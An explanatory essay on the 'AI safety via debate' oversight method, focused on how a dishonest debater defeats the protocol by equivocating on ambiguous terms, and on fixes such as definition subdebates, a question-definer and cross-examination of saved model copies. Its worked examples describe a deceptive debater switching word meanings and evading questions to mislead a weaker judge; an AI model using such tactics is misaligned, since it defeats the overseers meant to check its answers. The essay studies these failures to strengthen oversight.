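# Debating the Meaning of Disputed Terms in AI Safety Debate

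## How debate works and how an ambiguous word defeats it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue before a person, or before a weaker model standing in for one, and training rewards whichever system wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They worried that a person can reward a good answer only if the person can recognise one. A second system could point out flaws that the person missed, but an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, so debate lets the two systems keep replying to each other's objections.

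Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, roughly by choosing whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, in that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has any reason to leave the other's mistakes unchallenged. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

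Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They call this an empirical matter, and the evidence so far is uneven. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate could beat consultancy when the debaters had read a passage that the judge had not, but the gains shrank in mathematics, coding and logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but results were mixed when weaker AI models judged.

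### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it halfway ("Wait, no… Hawaii!") loses.

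The full case for an answer is an argument tree, which consists of a claim, the subclaims meant to support it, their subclaims, and so on down to claims the judge can check. Nobody could show a judge the whole tree, but the opponent chooses which branch to debate, and a capable opponent chooses the weakest. If the claim survives there, the judge has good reason to think it would have survived on any other branch. Similarly, amateur Go players watching two professionals cannot evaluate the moves, but they can count the score at the end, and one finished game is decent evidence of who is stronger.

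Irving and colleagues work through a cleaner example, counting the primes up to some enormous number. The judge can test one number for primality but cannot test billions. So Alice states a count for the whole range and another for its lower half, which fixes her count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until a single number remains for the judge to test.

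In a small example, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to put the extra one somewhere, so she correctly claims four primes from 1 to 8 and falsely claims three from 9 to 16. Bob picks the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the second group. Now she claims one prime in the pair 13 and 14 and one in the pair 15 and 16. Bob picks 15 and 16, Alice has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5. Bob needed three choices to expose the error. Each choice halves the range, so a range of a billion numbers would need about thirty.

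An honest Alice has nothing to fear from this procedure, since every half that Bob could pick carries a correct count.

### What the theory guarantees

Irving and colleagues generalise the example into a theorem that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, given optimal play, polynomially many statements and a judge that runs in polynomial time. A polynomial quantity grows like the square or the cube of the question's length, whereas an exponential one doubles with every extra symbol. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can go through exponentially many numbers while remembering only the running total. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is also in PSPACE.

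The proof treats a debate as a chain of "there is" and "for every" conditions. If Alice speaks once and the judge then decides, she can win if there is a statement that makes the judge say yes. Questions of this form make up the class NP, whose answers are easy to check though perhaps hard to find. If Bob replies before the judge decides, Alice can win only if there is a statement she can make such that, for every reply by Bob, the judge still says yes. Each further statement adds a link to the chain. A standard result is that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a chain, with polynomially many links and an easy check at the end.

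Conversely, debate in its basic form cannot go beyond PSPACE, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup*. A computer could work out who wins any such debate by trying one line of play at a time, using only enough memory to hold one transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that debate can decide all the same questions even if the number of places the judge looks at in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

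A debate protocol is trustworthy if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that a debater defending a correct answer can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater defending an incorrect answer can be beaten. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) quantifies both properties. In its setup, debater A argues for "yes", debater B argues for "no", and there are two fixed thresholds, *c* above one half and *s* below it.

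- Completeness: if the true answer is yes and A plays the honest strategy, the judge says yes with probability at least *c*, against every possible B.
- Soundness: if the true answer is no and B plays the honest strategy, the judge says yes with probability at most *s*, against every possible A.

When nothing in the game is random, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the honest side always wins. In the prime game, the honest Alice illustrates completeness, and Bob's search for the number 15 illustrates soundness.

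Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", and the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Later theorists have mainly tried to relax that assumption, partly because a dishonest debater whose opponent has limited computing power can build an argument with a flaw that neither of them can find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest recent result. It gives a protocol for questions that break down into subclaims and whose answers don't depend on a small error in any of them. On every such question, honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other debater does.

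The theorem also assumes that each statement keeps a single truth value throughout the debate. This assumption rarely gets discussed because it is harmless in mathematics. The judge in the theorem is a function that takes a string of symbols and returns a verdict, and "15 is prime" is false in every round. An English sentence with an ambiguous word can be true on one reading and false on another, and the reading can change between rounds.

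### One word, two readings

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people as the debaters. The questions were short, confusing physics puzzles. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and drew attention away from the weak spots. So the team introduced explicit recursion, in which the debaters choose one disputed claim, the next round is about that claim alone, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This applies the prime game's procedure to ordinary arguments. After this change, the dishonest debaters turned to ambiguity.

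The team's own example again uses primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the range and says that there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and two "between 5 and 10". If the honest debater challenges the second count, the dishonest debater says that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the honest debater objects instead that the two ranges overlap, the dishonest debater says that "between" excludes 5, so they don't. Either reply would work if the debater never had to give the other, but by using both, the debater counts 5 twice.

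The general pattern is equivocation, the use of one term with different meanings in different parts of an argument. A debater wants to establish a false conclusion Y and offers two premises, "X" and "X implies Y". X can be read as X1, which is true but does not imply Y, or as X2, which implies Y but is false. The debater claims to have meant X1 when the opponent attacks "X", and X2 when the opponent attacks "X implies Y". No single reading makes both premises true, but the debater never has to defend both under the same reading.

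This can sound natural, as in one of the physics puzzles, where an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" may mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air.

| Reading | Is "X" true? | Does "X implies Y" hold? |
|---|---|---|
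| "Between 5 and 10" includes 5 (X1) | Yes: 5 and 7 | No: the total counts 5 twice |
| "Between 5 and 10" excludes 5 (X2) | No: only 7 | Yes |
| "The iceberg" means the ice alone (X1) | Yes: the ice sits lower | No: the total displacement need not rise |
| "The iceberg" means ice and air together (X2) | No: its displacement stays the same | Yes |

Other words in that sentence besides "the iceberg" are ambiguous too. Barnes and colleagues found that "displacement" could mean either the volume of ice below the waterline or the displacement caused by the weight of the ice. They also found that "weight" had two reasonable meanings, which differ slightly because air also buoys the iceberg up a little.

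Debate is efficient because a single path can stand for the whole tree, and the trick exploits this. One path is normally enough because a false conclusion must have a false step somewhere, and the honest debater can steer the debate to it. When X is ambiguous, the honest debater has no false step to go to. Whichever premise they pick turns out to be true by the time the judge looks at it, and the recursion has left the other premise behind. In the prime game, Bob would name the half that is wrong, and the error would then move to the other half.

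Barnes and colleagues liken this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, which Shackel named in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*. In a medieval motte-and-bailey castle, the bailey was pleasant land behind a ditch, and the motte was a dank stone tower to which the owners withdrew under attack. Some doctrines similarly combine an exciting position that nobody can really defend with a dull one that their defenders retreat to until the criticism stops. The simplest case on Shackel's list, the "Troll's Truism", is the closest match to X1 and X2. It is a mildly ambiguous statement that is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on the other. Shackel thinks that pointing out the fallacy always defeats the doctrine, because people who know the doctrine can see its defenders switching between the two positions. A debate judge is badly placed to see the switch, because the judge is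 supposed to concentrate on the last round, and the retreat happened between that round and an earlier one.

### Why the judge cannot simply punish ambiguity

A rule that whoever makes an ambiguous statement loses would not work, because the honest debater would lose too. Under the OpenAI rules, a claim and the two to four claims supporting it had to fit into 250 characters, or about two sentences. Nobody can specify what "the displacement due to the iceberg" means in that space and still have room for an argument. Longer statements would help a little, but breaking a question into pieces small enough for the judge removes the context that readers usually need to work out which meaning a word has.

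A speaker can also use an ambiguous word without equivocating. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, imagines a biology teacher who argues that bats are mammals, that bats fly, and that therefore some mammals fly. "Bat" is ambiguous, but the argument is fine. If the second premise were "bats have handles", the teacher would be equivocating. The difference, for Stoneham, is whether the speaker has reasons for both premises under the same reading of the word. Anyone can tell this in the bat example, but it is harder when someone argues that socialism presupposes equality, that equality is impossible because people differ, and that socialism is therefore mistaken. The wording alone does not show whether the speaker is equivocating on "equality". A debate judge would have to find out the speaker's reasons, which is mostly impossible with ten minutes and a short transcript.

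If X has only two possible meanings, X1 and X2, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intends, so Barnes and colleagues say this case need not be a problem. Ambiguity becomes a problem when making X precise would take more text than the judge can read, because every clarification then leaves at least two readings for the dishonest debater to choose between. The honest debater can instead explain to the judge that the reading that makes this premise true would make an earlier premise false. When the team tried this, it sometimes worked, but not reliably, even with concepts as simple as volume and displacement.

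They also describe the worst case formally. It is a halving debate like the one about primes, but about a long computation in which each state of the computer is too large to write into the transcript, so the debaters can offer only short descriptions that each fit an enormous number of exact states. The dishonest debater describes a beginning, a middle and an end. Many of the states that fit the middle description follow from some state that fits the beginning, and many others lead to some state that fits the end, but none does both. The honest debater knows that one half of the computation is wrong but has no practical way to find out which, because the number of questions needed grows exponentially.

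Ambiguity is harder for a judge to detect when the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Irving and colleagues had hoped that a judge could check a step of reasoning without understanding the words in it. For example, someone who has never heard of a "free functor" may still see that a conclusion about free functors follows from three premises that both debaters accept. But this check works only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout, and a judge who does not know a term cannot tell when its meaning changes.

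Debate designers still have to plan for ambiguity. Carro and colleagues required their AI debaters to stick to one line of reasoning, partly to stop them exploiting ambiguous language. They were concerned that models trained to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and express it in different words, which is almost the reverse of the dishonest debater's trick.

### Three ways to respond

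A debater who suspects a word is ambiguous can challenge it. The two sides then hold a smaller debate, called a definition subdebate, about which meaning the word has or should have, and the main argument resumes with that meaning fixed. The OpenAI rules, described in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, include a similar move. They add to every round a "meta-debate" question about which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round. When individually correct claims are misleading together, the honest debater can recurse on that question instead of on any one claim.

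The OpenAI team tried to resolve ambiguity by holding the debater to one meaning, using what they called cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued.

The remaining option is to avoid the term, either by restating the argument without it or by asking the judge a question that does not depend on it. Barnes and Christiano took a step in this direction with the word "true". Because France has no king, it is notoriously hard to say whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false, so they stopped asking the judge whether claims were true and instead asked which of two answers to a question was better.

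## The case for opening a subdebate about the meaning of a term

When an argument in a debate is flawed, the opponent can already object to it, and the debaters argue about the objection until the judge can settle it. An argument that needs one word to mean two things is flawed, so the natural response is to object to the word and argue about its meaning. The honest debater would only have to show that the word has more than one meaning and that the argument fails once everyone sticks to one of them. They would not have to prove that the opponent switched meanings on purpose.

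### An objection under the 2020 rules

The rules that the OpenAI team published in 2020 have room for such an objection, though they contain no separate procedure for definitions. At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The judge's task is to decide whether the claim with the objection attached is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Barnes and colleagues set out the steps of a round:

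1. Both debaters support their side with two to four subclaims, writing at the same time.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument. They can object to a particular subclaim or to the argument's structure, which is the step from the subclaims to the claim.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it criticises. A debater who challenges an objection is prepared to lose the game over it.
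4. The debate recurses on one challenged objection, which becomes the subject of a new round. The winner of the new round wins the game.
5. Each new round uses up one unit of a depth limit. When the limit reaches zero, or no challenged objection remains, the judge arbitrates. The judge reads every round but concentrates on the last and uses the others for context.

The team had no settled rule for choosing among several challenged objections. They let the dishonest debater choose, so that the rules would have to work in the worst case. They also told the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and so to accept anything both debaters agreed on. If both debaters agree on what a term means, the judge therefore doesn't need to consider it further.

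Debaters write simultaneously because the team had noticed that whoever chose the framework for a question had an advantage. A dishonest debater would often break the problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were true within that breakdown. An honest debater who could only attack the framework did worse than one who also had their own argument. Definitions are part of a framework, so the same presumably holds for them. Because both debaters write at the same time, one who objects to the other's wording has also had to commit to wording of their own.

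### Two primes between 5 and 10

The false count of five primes up to 10, made up of three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", comes from a longer example debate by Barnes and colleagues. That debate starts with a claim that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight) and narrows to the numbers up to 10 after the honest debater objects.

The right total is four on either reading. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, both counts contain the 5, and the total is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. If it excludes 5, the second count should be one, and the total is 3 + 1 = 4. (Whether the phrase includes 10 makes no difference, since 10 is not prime.)

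Under the 2020 rules, the dishonest debater can win the game by switching between the readings, whether the honest debater objects to the second count or to the overlap. Making both objections doesn't help, because the debate recurses on only one of them and the dishonest debater chooses which one.

The honest debater could win without finding out what the opponent meant by making a single objection that covers both readings: "'Between 5 and 10' either includes 5, so you count 5 twice, or excludes 5, so only 7 is left." This takes fewer than 100 of the 250 characters available for objections. If the dishonest debater concedes it, their argument now contains its own refutation. If they challenge it, they have to defend a reading on which there are two primes in the range and the counts also add up to five. No such reading exists, which the judge can confirm by trying both and checking the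 previous round for the first count.

So in a case this small, pointing out that the word is ambiguous is enough. In general, removing every ambiguity this way is too hard, because the possible combinations of readings multiply with each ambiguous word. In the iceberg puzzle, "the iceberg", "displacement" and "weight" each had at least two readings, so there were at least eight combinations. An objection that dealt with eight would have room for about 31 characters on each. Ten such words would have at least 1,024 combinations.

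The best reason to hold a debate about a word, instead of just complaining about it, is that a definition subdebate can settle one word at a time, so ten disputed words need at most ten rulings. Often one ruling will be enough, because most ambiguities in an argument don't affect whether it works. This saves work only if each ruling is short and clear. If nobody can define the word in a text that the judge has time to read, a ruling on it will be ambiguous too.

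### Disputes about what the answers imply

In the later rules that Barnes and Christiano describe, debaters answer subquestions instead of asserting subclaims, and each may propose a different answer to the other's subquestions. Every round also includes the meta-debate question of what the round's answers together imply. In the prime example, the debaters would have answered "three" and "two" to the subquestions, and the meta-debate question would be whether those answers favour a total of five or four.

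This does not stop equivocation by itself, since the dishonest debater can recurse into the meta-debate question and say there that "between" excludes 5. But the rules do not restrict subquestions to facts about the world, so the honest debater could add the subquestion "Does 'between 5 and 10' include 5?" and answer it. The dishonest debater would have to accept that answer or propose another, and the meta-debate question would then be about all the answers together, including the one about what "between" means.

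Another of the later rules could help in a similar way, although Barnes and Christiano introduced it to handle uncertainty about facts, and applying it to words is an extrapolation. Sometimes an honest debater knows that two of the opponent's claims cannot both be true but does not know which is false. Giving each claim a probability of 50% would not show that they conflict. So the debater gives the first claim 50% and then, assuming the first is true, gives the second 0%. An equivocating argument has the same structure. The honest debater may not know whether the opponent will include 5, but does know that if there are two primes in the range, the counts can't add up to five. The rule would work here only if the judge, when considering the second claim, still remembered which reading had made the first one true.

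A reader of their post suggested going further and debating the character of the opponent's argument. When neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, the honest debater could at least argue that the whole argument is of that suspicious type. One author agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that experts' suspicions often rest on instinct, such as a feeling that an approach to a physics problem will get messy, and that debate is bad at conveying instincts to a judge. An accusation of equivocation should be easier to explain, because the accuser can write down the two readings and show where the argument uses each.

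### Whose meaning is in dispute

Debaters who disagree about a word may be disagreeing about what the speaker meant, what the word means in the question or in ordinary usage, or what it ought to mean for the purpose at hand. The judge would need different evidence in each case.

In 1977, a pilot at Tenerife radioed "We are now at takeoff", meaning that the plane was lifting off. The controller thought it was waiting on the runway, and 583 people died in the runway collision that followed. Walton (2000), in *New Dialectical Rules For Ambiguity*, uses this case to show that ambiguity can matter a great deal, and proposes ten rules for choosing a reading when the speaker is not there to ask. The rules draw on maxims that courts use to interpret statutes and religious scholars use to interpret scripture.

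A debate judge could apply several of Walton's rules to a transcript. If the speaker defined the word earlier, that definition holds. If the speaker first used the word in a clear sense, later uses probably have the same sense. If a word occurs twice in the same text, it is presumed to mean the same thing both times. A judge who applied that last rule across rounds, not just within the final one, would catch the dishonest debater in the prime example. Walton also gives some weight to the speaker's own stated preference, but only some, because a speaker may switch meanings after seeing that the original one causes problems, as a dishonest debater does whenever the honest debater objects.

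At other times everybody knows what the speaker meant, and the dispute is about whether that meaning is relevant. Jan Albert van Laar, in *Ambiguity in a Dialectical Perspective*, discusses a Dutch man with a suspended licence who had been drinking beer. He walked alongside his car, pushing it towards a car park with the engine running, and the police arrested him. In van Laar's version of the trial, the defence argues that the man did not drive, and that a court can convict him only if he did. He did not drive in the narrow sense of the word, but the law uses the wide sense, in which he did. The judge only has to know what "drive" means in the statute, not what the defence lawyer meant by it.

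In AI debate, the question takes the place of the statute. The OpenAI team's physics puzzles were sometimes worded unclearly, and Barnes and Christiano did not want debates to turn into arguments about definitions, which they regarded as mostly an artefact of their experiments. So they appointed a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge, to rule on what the puzzle meant. The question-definer could read other puzzles from the same set to learn which simplifications were normal, but saw neither the debate nor the answer.

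A referee like this is quicker than a subdebate and hard for either debater to manipulate. Where one is available, there is little reason to argue about the question's wording. But someone must be able to say what the question means. For questions that debaters write during a debate, a member of the OpenAI team suggested using a snapshot of the questioner, so that the question would mean whatever the questioner would have said it meant when writing it. The same person was less sure about the question that starts the debate, which comes from a human who may not have thought through every case. It was unclear, for instance, whether its meaning could include things the human did not know when asking.

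The remaining disputes are about which definition to adopt. A commenter on the OpenAI write-up gave the example "Are viruses alive?" Neither the speaker nor a dictionary can settle this, because the ordinary meaning of "alive" is too vague to classify viruses. The judge would have to consider why the questioner wants the answer. A hospital that asks how long a virus stays alive on a door handle wants to know how long it can infect someone, whereas a biologist interested in metabolism may want a different definition. Walton also has a rule for this, which is to prefer the reading that contributes most to the goal of the conversation.

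A referee is less useful here, since there may be no existing meaning to report, and the debaters may be able to tell the judge what would follow from each definition. The reader dealt with viruses by understanding the complications and no longer asking whether they are alive, but pointed out that this fails for some questions of value. Someone who gives up the word "right" as too vague may still have to choose between two actions. *The dialectic of ambiguity* (Van Laar, 2003) studies real arguments of this kind, including exchanges about "unbearable suffering" in the Dutch parliament's debate on euthanasia and about "cause" in a lawsuit over tobacco. It would be strange to let the legislator who first used the phrase "unbearable suffering" decide what it means.

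### Deciding the game or returning to the argument

Under the 2020 rules, whoever wins the last round wins the game, so a dispute about a word would decide the whole game. The advantage of this rule is that it keeps the debate on a single path, so the judge only has to answer one narrow question at the end and never has to return to earlier questions.

An honest debater with a correct answer could lose over the meaning of a word. Suppose the honest debater says that there are three primes up to 5 and one between 5 and 10, which makes four. The dishonest debater objects that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, so there are two primes in that range. If the honest debater challenges this, and the judge thinks that "between" normally includes the endpoints, the honest debater loses despite having the right total. If the honest debater concedes, the objection becomes part of the argument, which now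 gives counts of three and two and no longer supports a total of four. The honest debater should have written "from 6 to 10", but nobody can foresee every word that an opponent will dispute.

Dishonest debaters would also have a strong incentive to dispute the meanings of words. Barnes and colleagues note that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better chance than that. A dispute about an ordinary word may offer close to a 50% chance. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding it, but when the objection is about a word, both chances may be poor.

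Alternatively, the subdebate can settle only what the term means. The debaters then substitute that meaning wherever the word occurs and return to their original claim. The OpenAI team did something like this with human debaters. If a debater gave an unexpected answer about what a statement meant, the players returned to the relevant round, the debater confirmed one answer, and they replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a debater who expected to lose could have kept rewinding the debate.

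Returning to the argument makes the judge's job easier. Against an equivocating debater, the judge can pick either reading, even at random, as long as both debaters must stick to it. If the judge rules that "between" includes 5, the honest debater attacks the addition, and if the judge rules that it excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the second count. The same is true of any argument from "X" and "X implies Y" to a false conclusion Y, provided that Y is clear, because at least one premise is false on every reading of X.

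An honest argument may work on only one reading of its terms, and would fail if the judge picked another. This suggests that speakers should choose the reading of the words in their own subclaims and then have to keep to it. An honest speaker can then choose the reading that works. The choice doesn't help a dishonest speaker, because every reading leaves a false premise.

Speakers cannot have the same freedom with words from the original question. The man with the car could use "drive" in the narrow sense throughout, and his lawyer could then prove that he had not driven in that sense, but the court was asking about the wide sense. Someone other than the speaker has to settle what these words mean, whether a question-definer or a judge who has heard both sides.

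The drawback of returning to the main argument is that the debate no longer follows a single path. The judge has to apply rulings from side debates to the main argument, and a mistaken ruling about the question's wording will affect everything that follows. The main argument may also need several side debates, each with its own ambiguous words, so the debate needs some limit on its length. A debater who has lost the argument about the word can still win the rest of the argument, so the judge may have to read much more before reaching a verdict.

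### Rules from argumentation theory

Argumentation theorists worked on this choice long before anyone proposed AI debate. Pragma-dialectics, a school founded by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, describes the rules two people would follow if they really wanted to resolve a disagreement. Its "usage rule", which *Evaluating Unclarity In Judicial Decisions* (2002) applies to court rulings, forbids unclear or confusingly ambiguous formulations and requires each side to interpret the other carefully. Someone can break the rule without meaning to. At any stage, either side may ask the other for a definition or clarification, and the other must provide it.

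In pragma-dialectics, two sides who disagree about a premise can hold a smaller discussion about it under the same rules, then return to the main argument. If the speaker wins the smaller discussion, the premise is established, but the speaker still has to show that it supports the conclusion.

Van Laar thinks that these rules describe how ideal speakers behave but leave out what should happen once somebody has been ambiguous. A football player who makes a nasty tackle breaks a rule and can be penalised for it but is still playing football, whereas a player who puts a second ball on the pitch is not. Van Laar wants to treat the first ambiguous use of a sentence like the tackle. Speakers cannot always avoid ambiguity, because they do not know which readings their listeners will see. But a speaker who repeats the sentence after the listener has complained, and before they have resolved the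 complaint, is no longer having a serious discussion.

In van Laar's model, the listener can make two kinds of complaint:

- An *ambiguity criticism* is a claim that a sentence has several readings in this context, together with a clear formulation of each. If it holds up, the speaker has to restate the whole argument so far without the ambiguous sentence, and the discussion continues.
- An *equivocation criticism* adds the prediction that the listener will win whichever reading the speaker chooses. The speaker can restate the argument here too, but if the speaker goes on to win, the listener has to withdraw the criticism. The speaker can accept the criticism only by giving up the conclusion.

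The objection "either you count 5 twice or only 7 is left" is an equivocation criticism. A debater who was merely unsure what the opponent meant could make an ambiguity criticism instead. So in van Laar's system, whether the criticism decides the game or the debaters return to the argument depends on how serious the critic says the problem is. This seems worth borrowing for AI debate, because it would let an honest debater ask for clarification without risking the game over the meaning of a word.

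Van Laar also puts the burden of proof on the critic, who has to write out the alleged readings and can't later complain that those formulations are ambiguous too. The speaker can adopt one of them or offer others. To check the readings, van Laar imagines an "utterance meaning machine" that applies the conventions of the language. The machine rejects a criticism if two of the readings mean the same thing or if the sentence cannot have one of them. When the conventions don't settle the matter, as with "drive" in the case of the man with the car, the critic gets the benefit of the doubt.

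That last rule is reasonable when one person is trying to persuade another, since an argument has to make sense to the person it is for. It is riskier in AI debate, where a dishonest critic could invent borderline readings of good sentences. The later system in van Laar (2010), *Ambiguity in argument*, lets speakers correct their own ambiguities and gives both sides ways to test whether a criticism or correction was appropriate, partly to stop them from demanding ever more precision.

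An AI debate would also need something to do the machine's job. A language model could perhaps do this, since language models are good at judging whether a phrase can have a given meaning in context. But the judge would then be relying on another AI system for the meaning of the words in the debate. Having the debaters argue about disputed readings avoids this, though it gives the judge more to read.

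Another difference is that van Laar's speaker restates the complete argument, using the chosen reading wherever the ambiguous sentence occurred. In AI debate, the complete argument may be far too large to write out. The debaters could restate the rounds that the judge has already seen, which is enough to expose the trick with the primes because both counts are in the same round. But if the two uses of a word are on different branches of the tree, the debate may never have visited one of them, so the debaters could not restate it.

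The model is also about choosing between readings a sentence already has. *The dialectic of ambiguity* notes that rules for offering and criticising definitions still need to be developed. Debate designers could therefore adapt van Laar's procedure fairly directly for words like "between" and "the iceberg". For "alive" or "unbearable suffering", where the debaters disagree about what the term should mean, the designers would have to work out what counts as winning the subdebate.

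## Fixing the meaning by questioning the speaker

A subdebate about "between 5 and 10" makes the judge decide what the phrase means. But either meaning works against an equivocating debater, as long as the debater has to keep to it. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the speaker choose the meaning and looked for a way to hold the speaker to that choice. Their method, cross-examination, relies on saving a copy of a debater in the middle of a debate and questioning that copy later, which is easy with an AI system and impossible with a person.

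### Questions to a saved copy

Whenever a debater writes a claim, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of that debater at that moment. The opponent can later pick any of these texts and question the copy that wrote it, with the question and the answer each limited to 200 characters. The copy has seen the debate only up to its own statement, so it has no record of which part of the argument the opponent has attacked since. The opponent can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and then quote one of the answers to the judge in place of an argument, so the judge spends no time on the others.

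In the debate about primes, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and = before objecting to anything. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater objects to the count of two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead. Either way, the dishonest debater has to choose a reading without knowing which objection will follow.

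A clever copy might try to guess what the honest debater will attack, but this wouldn't help much. Other copies saved at the same moment would tend to make the same guess and give the same answer, and the honest debater only needs a consistent answer. A leading question is riskier, since "Doesn't your total count 5 twice?" reveals the planned attack. But the honest debater can put that question to one copy and "Isn't 7 the only prime there?" to another. If the copies adapt their answers to the questions, the answers will contradict each other.

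Cross-examination also lets an honest debater use a word in two senses, as people often do with "weight". Each statement has its own copy of the debater, which can explain what the word meant there.

Letting the opponent pick one answer out of ten is harder on honest debaters. If an honest copy words each answer badly 5% of the time, and the slips are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten answers contains a slip. The opponent could quote that one, and a judge who sees only the quotation would not know about the other nine. Showing the judge how often the copy gave each answer would be safer.

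### The iceberg under questioning

Suppose the ice in the iceberg weighs 90 tonnes and the air trapped inside it weighs nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and a tonne of water fills one cubic metre, so the iceberg displaces 90 cubic metres. At first, this might consist of 70 cubic metres of ice and 20 of trapped air below the waterline. When the air escapes and water takes its place, the iceberg sinks until 90 cubic metres of ice are below the waterline. The total displacement is still 90 cubic metres, so the water level in the tub stays the same.

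The dishonest debater argues that the iceberg sinks lower, that its displacement therefore increases, and that the water therefore spills over. The honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. Barnes and colleagues go through the possible replies:

- **Only the ice.** The displacement does increase in this sense, so the honest debater leaves that claim alone and attacks the step from there to the overflow. Water spills over only if the total displacement rises, and the extra 20 cubic metres of ice merely replace the air.
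- **Ice and air.** Now the overflow would follow if the displacement increased, so the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. The ice sinks, but the air doesn't sink with it. It escapes, and the total stays at 90.
- **Neither, or no answer.** The honest debater rephrases the question to deal with whatever the copy objected to. If the copy still won't answer, the honest debater quotes the exchange to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive.

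The last case is the weak point. The team replied that a debater cannot build an argument without making specific claims. If a copy won't say whether it accepts some claim, the debater can hardly rely on that claim later, because the opponent will quote the earlier refusal. This seems right for claims the argument openly uses. But an honest debater sometimes has good reason to reject a question. Someone who meant the weight of the displaced water, for example, would have to answer "neither" to the question about the iceberg. The judge would then have to tell a fair refusal from an evasive one in a subject they don't understand well. Barnes and colleagues themselves thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

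### A computation too large to describe

Asking a debater to choose between two readings is useful but hardly needs saved copies, since the honest debater could have asked at the time. Copies matter more when there are too many readings to list. The team's formal example is the computation whose states are too large to write into the transcript. It has 2ⁿ steps, and the dishonest debater claims a false final state.

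The honest debater can handle the first split. In the team's example, exactly one middle state follows from the start, and exactly one leads to the claimed end. These two states differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater can ask for that bit and learn which half to challenge. But after another split or two, the beginning and end of the disputed stretch are vague as well, and the honest debater can no longer find the error by asking for a few bits.

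Cross-examination gets around this by questioning a copy from the start of the game. Suppose this copy gives one answer more than half of the time for each bit of every state. Together, these usual answers form a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. Since the record ends in a false state, at least one state in it does not follow from the one before. The honest debater can repeatedly halve the record, each time choosing a half that contains such a step. If the computation has 1,024 steps, ten choices lead to a single step, even if each state is a million bits long.

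A single step involves only a few bits, so the judge can read them all. If the dishonest debater reports the same bits as the early copy would, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a bit, the honest debater asks early copies about that bit until one of them contradicts the new answer. Copies that answer at random don't help the dishonest debater either, because ten random answers to a yes-or-no question have only a 1 in 512 chance of all agreeing.

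Cross-examination therefore extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists think it is much larger. A standard example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries so that no two neighbours match. The map is described only by a short program that computes whether two given countries share a border.

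Nobody could write such a colouring down, but if a debater says that one exists, the opponent can ask for the colour of any country. The opponent asks one copy of the debater about a country and a separate copy about its neighbour. If both answer "red", the colouring is invalid. Without separate copies, the debater could answer "red" for the first country and then choose a different colour for its neighbour.

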